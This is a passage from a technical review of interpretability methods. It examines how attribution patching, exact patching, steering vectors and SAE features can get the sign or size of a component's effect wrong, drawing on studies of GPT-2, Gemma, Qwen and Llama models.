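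The third team in the competition, Nikankin and colleagues, paid the most attention to sign. They noticed that an edge's score could be positive on some prompts and negative on others from the same task, so they repeatedly resampled the training prompts at random, recalculated the average scores each time, and discarded edges whose sign was unstable. They also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute score. This lets a researcher adjust the balance between promoters and suppressors to suit CPR or CMD. Finally, the team chose the edges by solving an optimisation problem instead of taking the highest-ranked ones.

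Arad and colleagues single out this entry for its CMD, which was 0.02 on IOI with GPT-2 small and 0.01 with Qwen-2.5. The best baselines scored 0.03 and 0.01, so there was little room for improvement. On the multiple-choice task with Llama-3.1, the entry did much worse than the same baselines, scoring 0.45 to their 0.13. Arad and colleagues suggest that removing unstable edges made the circuits behave more like the full model. That is plausible, but they report the team's three changes only in combination, so it's unclear how much the sign filter contributed.

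The filter addresses sign errors caused by sampling noise. It also removes edges whose real effects differ from prompt to prompt, as in Rana's experiment with forbidden words, because their average effects are near zero and change sign easily. But the filter compares a method's scores only with the same method's scores on other samples, so an edge that gets the same wrong sign every time passes the filter and stays in the circuit.

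## Fast estimates compared with exact interventions

Researchers don't know the full circuit behind a real model's behaviour, but they can measure the effect of a single component by patching it alone. They can then compare a faster method's estimates with these measurements, counting the wrong signs and calculating how far off the sizes are.

The most common fast method is attribution patching, the basis of EAP in the circuit benchmark. Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component on every prompt. That is manageable for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, but a single layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. The backward pass calculates how the output would respond to a tiny change in each internal number.

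### From slope to effect

Write a for a component's activation on the original prompt, δ for the change that the patch makes to it, and M for the output measure as a function of that activation. The exact effect of the patch is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

and Taylor's theorem splits it into

Δ = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here g is the gradient, the slopes of M with respect to each number in a. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how those slopes change as the activation moves. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term, g·δ. It measures the slopes at the original activation and assumes they stay the same up to the patched one.

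Suppose the first-order term is +0.4, the second-order term is −0.7 and the remainder is negligible. Attribution patching reports that the patch raises the output by 0.4, when it actually lowers it by 0.3. If a researcher applied only a fraction t of the patch, the output would change by 0.4t − 0.7t². It would rise at first, peak at +0.06 with 29 percent of the patch in place, and drop below its starting value after 57 percent. The reported slope is correct, but it describes a much smaller change than the one the researcher asked about. (The users in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem make the opposite mistake, because they read a score for a large change as if it described a small one.)

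Other second-order terms produce other errors:

| First-order term (reported) | Second-order term | Exact effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.8 | Reports half the true size |
| +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | Reports twice the true size |
| +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | Reports an effect where there is none |
| +0.4 | −0.7 | −0.3 | Reports the wrong sign |
| 0 | +0.4 | +0.4 | Misses the effect |

The sign reverses only when the second-order term has the opposite sign to the first-order term and is larger in magnitude. If the output curves the same way on most prompts, the error is systematic, and averaging over more prompts will not remove it.

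The last row can apply to every component at once. Some researchers measure output by KL divergence, the distance between the patched model's predictions and the original ones. This distance is zero before any patch and can't go lower, so its slope there is zero in every direction, and attribution patching scores every component zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) avoided the problem by using measures such as the logit difference.

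### Poor estimates that found the right edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced EAP in that paper and checked its scores against exact patching in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The match was weak, with an R² of 0.27 (the fitted line accounted for 27 percent of the variation) and a slope of 0.53.

They take the slope to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but the slope alone doesn't establish this. In an ordinary regression, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two scores' standard deviations. The correlation here is 0.52 (the square root of 0.27), so a slope of about a half means the standard deviations were almost equal, and the scatter is enough to explain the slope. They have better evidence for a few outlying edges, where they applied the patch gradually and found that the output curved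 away from the straight line. The estimate for those edges was therefore too large, as in the second row of the table.

Even so, EAP was good at detection. Averaged over three tasks, it had the highest AUC for recovering circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand, ahead of a much slower search based on exact patching. Syed and colleagues call this surprising, since EAP only approximates the quantity that the slower search measures. But they ranked edges by absolute score, so this AUC, like the AUROC in the ten-component example, doesn't measure whether the scores' signs or sizes are correct.

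### A reliability score

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the error in attribution patching comes mostly from the nonlinear response of the rest of the network to the changed activation, rather than from the curvature of the patched neuron's own response. In three models, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750 percent, worse than no correction.

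They therefore calculate the second-order term for the whole network. This doesn't require the full Hessian, only its product with δ, which a second backward pass supplies. On Pythia-410M, the calculation took 2.2 seconds per prompt compared with 0.8 for attribution patching. They use the result in two ways. Adding it to the estimate gives a corrected estimate, and dividing its absolute value by that of the first-order term gives a reliability score:

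reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g·δ|

A score near 0 means the straight line is a good approximation. As Zhang and Wang note, a score near 1 means the omitted term could change the estimate's size or sign.

The score doesn't distinguish those two cases because it discards the sign of the second-order term. The first and third rows of the table both score 1.0, although the exact effect is twice the estimate in the first and zero in the third. The calculation already produces the sign, so keeping it would require no extra computation. The ratio would then be +1 in the first row, −1 in the third and −1.75 in the fourth, and any value below −1 would predict a reversal.

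Zhang and Wang tested how well the score finds estimates that are off by more than 50 percent. In a sample of 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M, its AUROC was 0.70. With a cut-off of 0.3, it flagged 40 percent of the estimates and caught 89 percent of the bad ones, but only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were bad. When they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, the AUROC rose above 0.97. Tiny effects are difficult for any relative measure because dividing by a number close to zero makes a trivial error look large.

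### Errors by model and task

For their main comparison, Zhang and Wang took the five components with the largest exact effects, averaged the absolute errors of the estimates for those components, and divided by the range of the exact effects. They used three tasks: IOI, factual completion, and one where the model finishes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a later year. Each table cell gives the error of attribution patching, then the error after a correction that splits the patch into five steps and applies the second-order formula to each.

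| Model | IOI | Later year | Factual completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18% → 3% | 44% → 23% | not tested |
| Pythia-410M | 22% → 18% | 36% → 21% | 69% → 64% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15% → 3% | not tested | 42% → 32% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% → 7% | 7% → 1% (one step) | 52% → 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% → 4% | 20% → 7% | 53% → 49% |
| Gemma-2-9B | not tested | not tested | 61% → 57% |

Attribution patching often gets the five largest effects badly wrong, and these are the ones researchers care about most. It is more accurate for typical components. The median relative error for attention heads was between 4 and 7 percent in the four models with reported figures.

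The correction can also make the estimate less accurate. On IOI with Pythia-410M, applying it in a single step raised the error from 22 to 47 percent, because the patch was so large that the remainder outweighed the second-order term. Applying it in five steps instead reduced the error to 18 percent.

On factual completion, the correction barely helps. Integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time, should approach the exact effect as it averages the slope at more points along the patch, but with ten points on Gemma-2-2B its error was also 41 percent. Since two different corrections left the same error, smooth curvature is probably not the main cause. The output may jump somewhere along the patch, or the estimates and the exact effects may not measure quite the same thing.

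Like other averages of numerical error, these percentages combine errors of sign and size. If the exact effects of heads range from −0.5 to +0.5, an estimate of 0 for an effect of +0.5 and an estimate of −0.25 for an effect of +0.25 both have an error of 50 percent.

### An important head in 27th place

Zhang and Wang report that head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) of GPT-2 small has an exact effect of 0.765 on the IOI task, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates 0.174, which is 4.4 times too small and ranks the head 27th, so anyone who kept only the top 20 heads would leave it out.

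The head's reliability score is 1.32, far above the cut-off of 0.3. The second-order term has the same sign as the estimate, so the correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and moves the head up to 12th place. The estimated top 20 now contains all of the true top 20 heads, compared with 19 before. But the corrected estimate is still about half the exact effect, so an estimate with a large size error would get a perfect score on a benchmark that checked only the list of heads.

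The error is also an underestimate, whereas the exaggeration ratio describes how selecting significant results inflates effect sizes. A benchmark that tested only for inflated effects would miss it. Attribution patching gets the sign of L4H11's effect right, so this example is not evidence of sign errors.

### Has anyone counted the wrong signs?

Zhang and Wang had exact effects for every component they scored, but they don't report how often attribution patching got the sign wrong. Their ranking measures use absolute scores, so a reversed sign would not lower the results.

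In a follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) don't give a count either. They tested Guided-AP, which exactly measures 256 neurons in a layer: 64 that represent the full range of estimates, and the 192 others with the largest estimates. It then adds the median error of the 64 to every estimate it has not checked. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time to exactly measure only the neurons with the largest estimates.

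The method works because errors on the same prompt often have the same sign. In 43 to 51 percent of cases, depending on the task, at least three quarters of a layer's errors had the same sign, meaning that most of the estimates were too high or most were too low. An estimate can be too low and still get the direction of the effect right.

Zhang and colleagues also corrected each attention head's estimated average effect over many prompts, using its average error on earlier prompts. They prove that the correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. On factual completion, the correction removed 75 to 79 percent of the error in two models. On IOI with Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52 percent, probably because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts were not typical.

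The published figures limit sign errors, because an estimate with the wrong sign is off by more than the size of the exact effect. Zhang and colleagues report that attribution patching's errors on Gemma-2-9B neurons add up to between 1.4 and 1.8 percent of the total absolute effect, so neurons whose estimates have the wrong sign account for less than 2 percent of that total, however many there are. For Pythia-410M, the flagging results above imply that about 16 percent of the estimates had errors above 50 percent. If each error was measured against the component's own effect, at most about 16 percent of the estimates had the wrong sign, and the actual share could be far lower.

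Sign errors are more likely where a patch changes a lot at once. In Zhang and Wang's tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median error was 5 percent for attention heads but 46 percent for the combined output of an MLP layer (a block of neurons that follows the attention heads in each layer). In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared estimated and exact effects for MLP layers in models they had trained to refuse harmful requests. They report that many estimates had the opposite sign to the exact effect, but they show the values only in charts and give no count.

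Some of those reversals may come from how the effects are scaled. Nguyen and colleagues measure how far a model leans towards refusal, and divide each exact effect by the harmless prompt's score minus the harmful prompt's score. That difference is normally negative, so dividing by it reverses the sign. Their formula for attribution patching has no such division. Unless they rescaled the attribution patching estimates before plotting them, the two methods would show opposite signs even where their effects matched before the division.

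Counting sign errors would take little extra work, but the count would need to exclude effects below a minimum size. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the last step of their exact measurements at higher numerical precision, Guided-AP's improvement on IOI with Gemma-2-9B fell from 17 to 10 percent. Rounding evidently matters for effects as small as a typical neuron's, and it could change their measured sign.

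### When exact patching misleads

Exact patching correctly measures what happens when a researcher changes a component, but the result can be misleading about what the component does when nobody interferes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain why with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her throw still made no difference to whether the bottle broke, because Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later.

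The backup name movers in GPT-2 small do more of the name movers' work when the name movers are missing. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 0.14, while patching the backups lowered it by 0.74. By this measure, the backups look about five times as important as the heads they replace.

They then held some later components at their original values so that these could not compensate. Nobody knows in advance which ones to hold, so they averaged over many random choices, and over different sets of components to patch together. The order reversed, with 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

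A made-up model with two heads shows how exact measurements can disagree. When both heads are working, the main head adds 3.0 to the output and the backup adds 0.5. Without the main head, the backup adds 3.3. With neither, the output is zero. Removing only the main head therefore lowers the output by 0.2, although that head was adding 3.0.

| Experiment | Main head | Backup head |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the head and let the other respond | 0.2 | 0.5 |
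| Remove the head and hold the other at its original value | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Start with both removed and restore only this head | 3.0 | 3.3 |

Every number in the table is exact. The main head's effect is 0.2 or 3.0 depending on the experiment, and the head ranks below the backup in two experiments and above it in the third.

Whether a fast estimate is wrong also depends on the choice of experiment. Suppose the backup responds only after the main head has lost more than half its output. Attribution patching uses the slope at the starting point, which then reflects only the main head, so it estimates an effect of 3.0. This exactly matches the head's contribution in the intact model but is 15 times the effect of removing the head.

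A head's direct contribution and its effect measured by removal can also differ in sign. When the rest of the model overcompensates for the removal, as in some of Rushing and Nanda's cases, removing a head that directly promotes an output increases that output, which makes the head look like a suppressor.

### Which effect is the true one

A benchmark should test a method meant to predict the result of patching against ordinary exact patching, in which the rest of the model responds to the change. Attribution patching is such a method, since its gradient includes the responses of later components. Engineers also use ordinary patching when they remove a component to change a model's behaviour, and other laboratories can repeat it without deciding which components to hold fixed.

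Holding components fixed is appropriate for testing a different claim, that a part produces the behaviour in the unmodified model. A score of 0.14 for the name movers would mislead someone who wants to know how GPT-2 normally finds the right name. But 1.16 is an average over many interventions, so it depends on how often the researchers patched each component or held it fixed, and no single experiment would reproduce it.

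Accounting for backups does not always produce better circuits. With one fixed configuration per model, JuntaLearner scored about the same on faithfulness and removal as ranking single heads by their signed effect under exact patching. Holding all later heads fixed during the search lowered both scores on all three models tested, although on Qwen3-1.7B it helped find heads whose removal did less damage to other tasks.

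A benchmark could publish both effects for each component under separate names, and grade each method against the effect it is meant to estimate. When the two effects have opposite signs, an answer of only "promotes" or "suppresses" can't be graded, because it doesn't specify which effect it describes.

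## Steering vectors that detect a concept and push the wrong way

Attribution patching at least estimates how a change will affect the output. Researchers using steering vectors often skip this step and infer the direction of a vector's effect from how well it detects a concept.

The usual steering vector, the mean-difference vector, is the average activation on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it. Suppose an attention head's activation has only two numbers. It is (2, 1) and (4, 1) on two texts with the concept, and (1, 0) and (1, 2) on two without it. The averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), so the vector is (2, 0). A text's score is the dot product of its activation and the vector. The texts with the concept score 4 and 8, and the other two score 2 each, so the AUROC is 1.0.

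On the texts used to build the vector, the gap between the two groups' average scores always equals the vector's squared length, which is 4 here. This gap can't be negative, so the vector points from "absent" to "present" by construction. Adding the vector also raises any activation's score by 4. Researchers therefore usually add the vector to promote the concept and subtract it to suppress the concept.

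Adding the vector is guaranteed to raise the score, but the effect on the output depends on how later parts of the model respond. Suppose two heads each read 1 when a text shows the concept and 0 otherwise, and the model's tendency to express the concept is three times the first reading minus the second. The tendency is then 2 for texts with the concept and 0 for other texts. Both heads detect the concept perfectly, but raising the second head's reading lowers the tendency. The same thing happened in the lasso example, where x₃ was high when y was high but raising x₃ alone lowered y.

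### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used detection to choose where to steer and in which direction. They took 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and trained a linear probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe reached 83.3 percent accuracy on held-out pairs. They then steered the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, shifting each head's activation towards "true" whenever the model produced a word.

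In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the method raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. The size of the gain depended on the direction used. In LLaMA-7B, which scored 30.5 percent without steering, mean-difference vectors raised the score to 42.3 percent, the probes' own directions to 34.8 percent, and random directions to 31.2 percent.

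Li and colleagues also tried directions found without labels, which are equally likely to point towards true or false answers. They used labels to decide which end of a direction was "true", so here too the sign came from detection. These results measure the combined effect of many heads, so a good overall result could include some heads that push the wrong way.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

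The first systematic evidence of reversals came from individual inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 sets of two-option questions about traits such as sycophancy. For each question, they measured the logit of the option that shows the trait minus the logit of the other option at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to +1.5. They then fitted a line to these differences, and its slope is the question's steerability. A question with a negative slope is anti-steerable, meaning that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on that question.

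In many of the datasets where steering was weak, nearly half the questions were anti-steerable, as one would expect if the vector were unrelated to the trait. For example, Tan and colleagues randomised whether option A or B showed the trait, so a vector that only made the model favour "A" would move half the questions the right way and half the wrong way, with an average effect of about zero. They found that the letter of the option, or whether it read "Yes" or "No", explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

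Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for ways to predict these failures in the same Llama model. Across 36 datasets, steering moved about a third of the questions the wrong way, with a range from 3 to 50 percent by dataset. Two measurements of the training activations predicted fewer reversals and larger effects:

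- Directional agreement is how closely the activation differences for individual questions line up with the average difference. If they point in many directions, the average represents few of them well.
- Separability is the distance between the two groups' average scores along the vector, relative to the spread within each group.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) covers the topic at greater length, reaches the same conclusions, and suggests that a single linear direction is often too simple to capture how a model represents a behaviour.

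Separability is closely related to AUROC, so these results are reassuring for anyone who relies on detection scores. The vectors that most often pushed the wrong way were also worse detectors, so a benchmark that scored only detection would have given them lower scores.

### Inverted steering vectors

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports vectors that detect a concept very well but suppress it when added. This reversal holds on average over a whole set of questions, not just on individual anti-steerable questions.

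The researchers tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on five concepts: corrigibility (accepting correction by humans), wealth-seeking, myopia (preferring a smaller reward sooner), refusal and truthfulness. In the main experiment, the models answered two-option questions, and the concept score measured how strongly they favoured the option that shows the concept. The researchers steered one attention head at a time, at more than 40 strengths between −200 and +200. They discarded strengths that damaged the answers, for instance by making the model choose the same letter more than 80 percent of the time.

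Their definition of an inverted steering vector combines three measurements:

- The AUROC of the vector as a detector must be high.
- The inverted effect must be large. This is the highest average concept score at any strength of zero or below, minus the lowest at any strength of zero or above.
- The rank correlation between strength and average concept score must be strongly negative. A value of −1 means that the score falls at every step as the strength rises.

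The last condition is necessary because a vector can have a large inverted effect without being reversed. If the concept score is 0.5 without steering and 0.8 at both −5 and +5, the inverted effect is 0.3, but so is the corresponding measure for a regular vector, which promotes the concept when added.

For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, Torop and colleagues selected the three heads with the largest inverted effects among those with a rank correlation of −0.5 or lower. They then measured these 45 vectors again on new questions, which guards against the exaggeration that comes from selecting large estimates. Many of the reversals were still strong and consistent. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen detected wealth-seeking answers very well (AUROC 0.97), but adding more of it made the model choose them less, with an inverted effect of 0.5 and a rank correlation of exactly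 −1.

This kind of sign error matters most for the argument about separate scores, because the Replication Index objection doesn't cover it. A larger sample would not fix the Qwen vector, because the response to steering was perfectly ordered, but in the wrong direction.

### How common inversion is

The 45 vectors show that inversion occurs in all 15 combinations, but not how common it is, because the researchers searched for the most inverted heads in every case. A search on corrigibility alone also found one inverted vector in Llama 3.1 8B (AUROC 0.95) and one in Ministral 8B (AUROC 0.97).

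For Gemma, however, Torop and colleagues also counted every vector that detected a concept well enough to be tested. They did this for attention heads and layer outputs (the running totals each layer passes to the next). The table gives the number of vectors with a rank correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction, summed over the five concepts.

| Where the vector was added | Minimum effect | Inverted | Regular |
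|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads (529 tested) | 0.1 | 85 | 95 |
| | 0.3 | 42 | 52 |
| | 0.5 | 21 | 32 |
| Layer outputs (91 tested) | 0.1 | 4 | 13 |
| | 0.3 | 0 | 9 |
| | 0.5 | 0 | 8 |

All 529 head vectors had an AUROC of at least 0.8, and most had at least 0.85. About two thirds of them had no strong, consistent effect in either direction. Of the 180 that did, 47 percent were inverted, so the sign taken from detection was right only slightly more often than chance.

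Steering layer outputs was much safer, with no inverted effect above 0.25. This fits the results of Tan and Braun, who steered layer outputs and saw average effects in the intended direction even where the effect was reversed on many individual questions. A layer's output combines contributions from many heads, so opposing ones may partly cancel. The counts cover one model answering two-option questions, and the rates could differ for other models or tasks.

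Torop and colleagues don't explain why a model would contain such heads. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small may be a parallel, since they attend to the correct name and lower its score. A head that detects a concept and suppresses it would be a good detector, but amplifying it would push the model away from the concept.

### Finding the sign without generating text

Steering each head, generating answers and grading them would reveal the sign directly, but it is slow. Torop and colleagues estimated that 128 heads in Gemma would take 127 hours on one graphics processor for a single concept. They devised a cheaper test that takes 2.6 hours and needs only ordinary forward passes, in which the model processes a question without writing an answer:

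1. Add the vector to the head at several positive and negative strengths.
2. At each later head that also detects the concept well, measure how far the later head's own detection score moves, divided by the usual spread of that score. If the score falls by 2 on average and its standard deviation is 4, the result is −0.5.
3. Find the slope of these results against steering strength, and average the slopes over the later heads.

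A negative average slope means that adding the vector makes later heads respond as if the concept were absent, so the test classifies the vector as inverted. On the 45 inverted and 45 regular vectors, the average slope separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.91, and classifying by its sign alone was correct 82 percent of the time. Among the 36 vectors with the strongest and most consistent effects, the AUROC rose to 0.99.

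The test would probably be less accurate on ordinary heads, because the 90 vectors were chosen for clear effects. The later heads could also be inverted themselves. The test uses a fall in their detection scores to predict that the concept will weaken in the output, and this same inference from detection to effect failed for the first head. The test seems to work because it averages over many heads, and the researchers describe it as a symptom of inversion rather than an explanation.

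### Correcting the signs

Torop and colleagues added the test to inference-time intervention to see whether wrong signs matter in practice. They chose heads by AUROC as before, then reversed the vector for any head with a negative average slope. The models now wrote free-form answers, and another language model graded them. They ran 30 experiments, one for each combination of three models, five concepts and two goals (promoting or suppressing the concept).

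The correction improved 27 of them, by between 0.9 and 138 percent. The corrected version also did better in 147 of 180 comparisons in which both versions steered the same number of heads, so choosing a better number of heads can't explain most of the gain. A further experiment, on refusal in Gemma, shows where the improvement came from. Scores run from 1 to 4.

| Method | Promoting refusal (higher is better) | Suppressing refusal (lower is better) |
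|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Standard intervention | 2.48 | 2.46 |
| Leaving out heads classified as inverted | 2.73 | 2.26 |
| Reversing heads classified as inverted | 3.18 | 2.15 |

Standard steering had almost no effect on refusal because some heads pushed toward it and others pushed away from it. A researcher could have wrongly concluded from this result that these heads have no influence on refusal. Leaving out the inverted heads produced an effect, and reversing them increased it.

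All three failures were in Qwen. When the goal was to suppress refusal, for example, the score started at 2.66. The standard method lowered it to 2.21, but the corrected version left it slightly above where it started, at 2.72. The test may have reversed some heads that were already pointing the right way. Automatic sign correction still needs to be checked against the model's answers.

### Wrong direction or no effect

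A steering vector that fails to promote a concept may be pushing the wrong way or not pushing at all. Reversing the vector fixes only the first problem. Researchers can tell the cases apart by steering in both directions, as in these made-up results:

| Concept score at −5 | At 0 | At +5 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Right direction |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Wrong direction |
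| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No average effect at this strength |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Both changes suppress the concept, perhaps by damaging the output |

In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's study, the SAE feature for AI disclaimers resembles the last row, because strongly suppressing it and strongly amplifying it both nearly eliminated the disclaimers. The pattern in the third row can also arise when opposite effects cancel, either across questions, as in Tan's weakest datasets, or across heads, as in Gemma's refusals.

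Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found several of these outcomes for one behaviour. They asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The model often made up an answer for the invented ones, although a probe on its activations told the two kinds of question apart with an AUROC of 1.0. The researchers then tried to use various detectors to make the model decline to answer:

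- The mean-difference vector also detected invented names perfectly, but adding it reduced refusals and increased made-up answers. This is a wrong direction.
- An SAE feature was active on 88 percent of the invented names and none of the real ones. Amplifying it up to 50 times did not change how often the model refused.
- A direction built from the model's output weights for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", reduced made-up answers from about 70 to 40 percent.

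The mean-difference vector and the cautious-words direction were nearly perpendicular, although both detected invented names almost perfectly. An activation in this model has 2,304 numbers, and many directions in such a space can separate the same two groups. A perfect AUROC therefore doesn't identify a unique direction, and the directions that achieve it can have opposite effects on the output. Most experiments used only 20 to 55 questions per condition, so the exact rates are uncertain.

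In other 2026 studies, good detectors had too little effect. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* reports that a probe on Llama-3.1-70B distinguished steps containing code from steps containing reasoning with an AUROC of 1.0, but the probe's direction suppressed the model's use of tools far less than a mean-difference vector did. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that classifiers could read five families of factual concepts from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering at that layer had no effect. Steering worked only at later layers, where the concepts lined up with directions that the model converts into words.

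One remedy is to account for a direction's influence on later layers when training the detector. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to the most influential directions. This lowered their median detection accuracy from 93.8 to 90.4 percent but made them substantially better at steering. A benchmark that scored only detection would rank the ordinary probes higher.

Steering can also fail when the detector is weak. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to correct wrong answers to trivia questions in seven models, none of which succeeded. The experiments steered in both directions at three strengths each, so a reversed sign can't explain the result. But steering can't supply a fact the model never learned, and the probes had AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.73.

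In one of Bajwa and Poesio's tests on deception, a probe direction from a family of detectors with AUROCs above 0.95 moved the model's judgements the wrong way, but only by about 0.09 of the gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. The model's written replies barely changed. It would be misleading to count this small reversal as the same error as the Qwen vector for wealth-seeking, and a minimum effect size would distinguish the two.

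### What AxBench records

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests detection and steering separately, using 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For detection, methods are scored by AUROC on how well they distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Some of the texts without the concept use a related word in a different sense.

To test steering, researchers add the vector while the model answers ordinary instructions. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any rating is low. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, while 0, 2 and 2 give 0. For each concept, the researchers try 14 strengths on half of the instructions and use the best one on the other half.

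| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature, chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The first three methods are practically tied on detection, but their steering scores differ by a factor of more than five. In the two SAE rows, choosing features by AUROC greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse, so it can be hard to predict one score from the other.

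Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, used the benchmark's concepts to test an AI agent that builds its own detection and steering vectors. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the benchmark's rankings and argues that SAEs can outperform the simple baselines.

AxBench scores detection and steering separately, which shows that a good detector can steer badly, but not why. The instructions are unrelated to the concept, so an unsteered answer will usually lack it and get a concept rating of 0. A vector that suppresses the concept instead of promoting it can't lower that rating, so it gets the same score as a vector with no effect. Zhang and Nanda found the same floor problem with probabilities.

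The choice of strength can also hide a reversal. If the candidate strengths include negative values, the procedure will pick a negative strength for an inverted vector and give the vector a good score without recording that its sign was wrong. If the candidates are all positive, an inverted vector will score close to zero. The vectors behind the linear probe's score of 0.098 could therefore include some that need only a change of sign and others that have no useful effect in either direction.

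## Sparse autoencoder features that predict errors

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's answers to multiple-choice questions can be corrected by suppressing SAE features that are usually active when it answers wrongly. Expecting this to work requires the same inference from detection to effect that failed for inverted steering vectors. The paper's output measure was the margin, which is the logit of the right answer's letter minus the highest logit among the wrong letters. The margin is positive when the right letter has a higher logit than every wrong letter.

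### From 81,304 features to 55

The experiments used two versions of Gemma 3, with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and eight datasets on subjects such as common sense, science, medicine and fact-checking. Each question appeared in three prompt formats and four answer orders. The smaller model answered 44 percent correctly and the larger one 59 percent.

The researchers trained probes with an L1 (lasso) penalty to predict errors from SAE features. Using activations at the last token of the prompt, the probes separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.72, and dataset averages ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. Activations on the question alone gave an AUROC of only 0.57, and those on the answer options gave 0.66.

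A positive coefficient in such a probe means that a more active feature makes the probe expect an error. Correlated features can give a lasso coefficient the wrong sign, so it is sensible to check whether a feature's coefficients agree across probes. Nourbakhsh and colleagues gave each coefficient a weight, which was larger for more accurate probes and higher-ranked features, and calculated

sign consistency = |sum of signed weights| / sum of absolute weights

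They kept features with a value of at least 0.60. Five equally weighted coefficients, four positive and one negative, give (4 − 1)/5 = 0.60, so a feature can pass with about a fifth of the total weight on coefficients of the opposite sign. They calculated the value separately for each part of the prompt and then averaged, so a feature could also pass with positive coefficients on the question and negative ones on the answer options. More importantly, the filter checks the direction of a correlation, and a feature can predict errors consistently without causing them.

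They also excluded features that mainly tracked the prompt format, the answer order, the letter of the right answer or the topic. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed all the filters, and the researchers kept the 300 with the strongest evidence.

The final selection used direct logit attribution, which multiplies a feature's activation by how much its direction raises the right letter's logit relative to the strongest wrong letter's. This left 55 features. Most of the selection rules favoured features whose attributions had a consistent direction, but one kept features with large attributions in both directions, so we should expect some instability in the later results.

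### Small shifts and few corrections

Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed one feature at a time on new questions where it was active. They set it to zero or to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. For comparison, they did the same to randomly chosen features that were also active on the test questions. The table combines the results for changes made on the question and on the answer options.

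| Result | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute shift in the margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Right answers spoiled | 0.158% | 0.089% |

The selected features shifted the margin more and corrected more wrong answers. Both differences were distinguishable from zero, but the difference in spoiled answers was not. The benefit was tiny in absolute terms. Across 41,280 interventions, the selected features corrected 35 answers and spoiled 36. The researchers tried five changes on each combination of feature and prompt, and the 35 corrections came from only 14 combinations.

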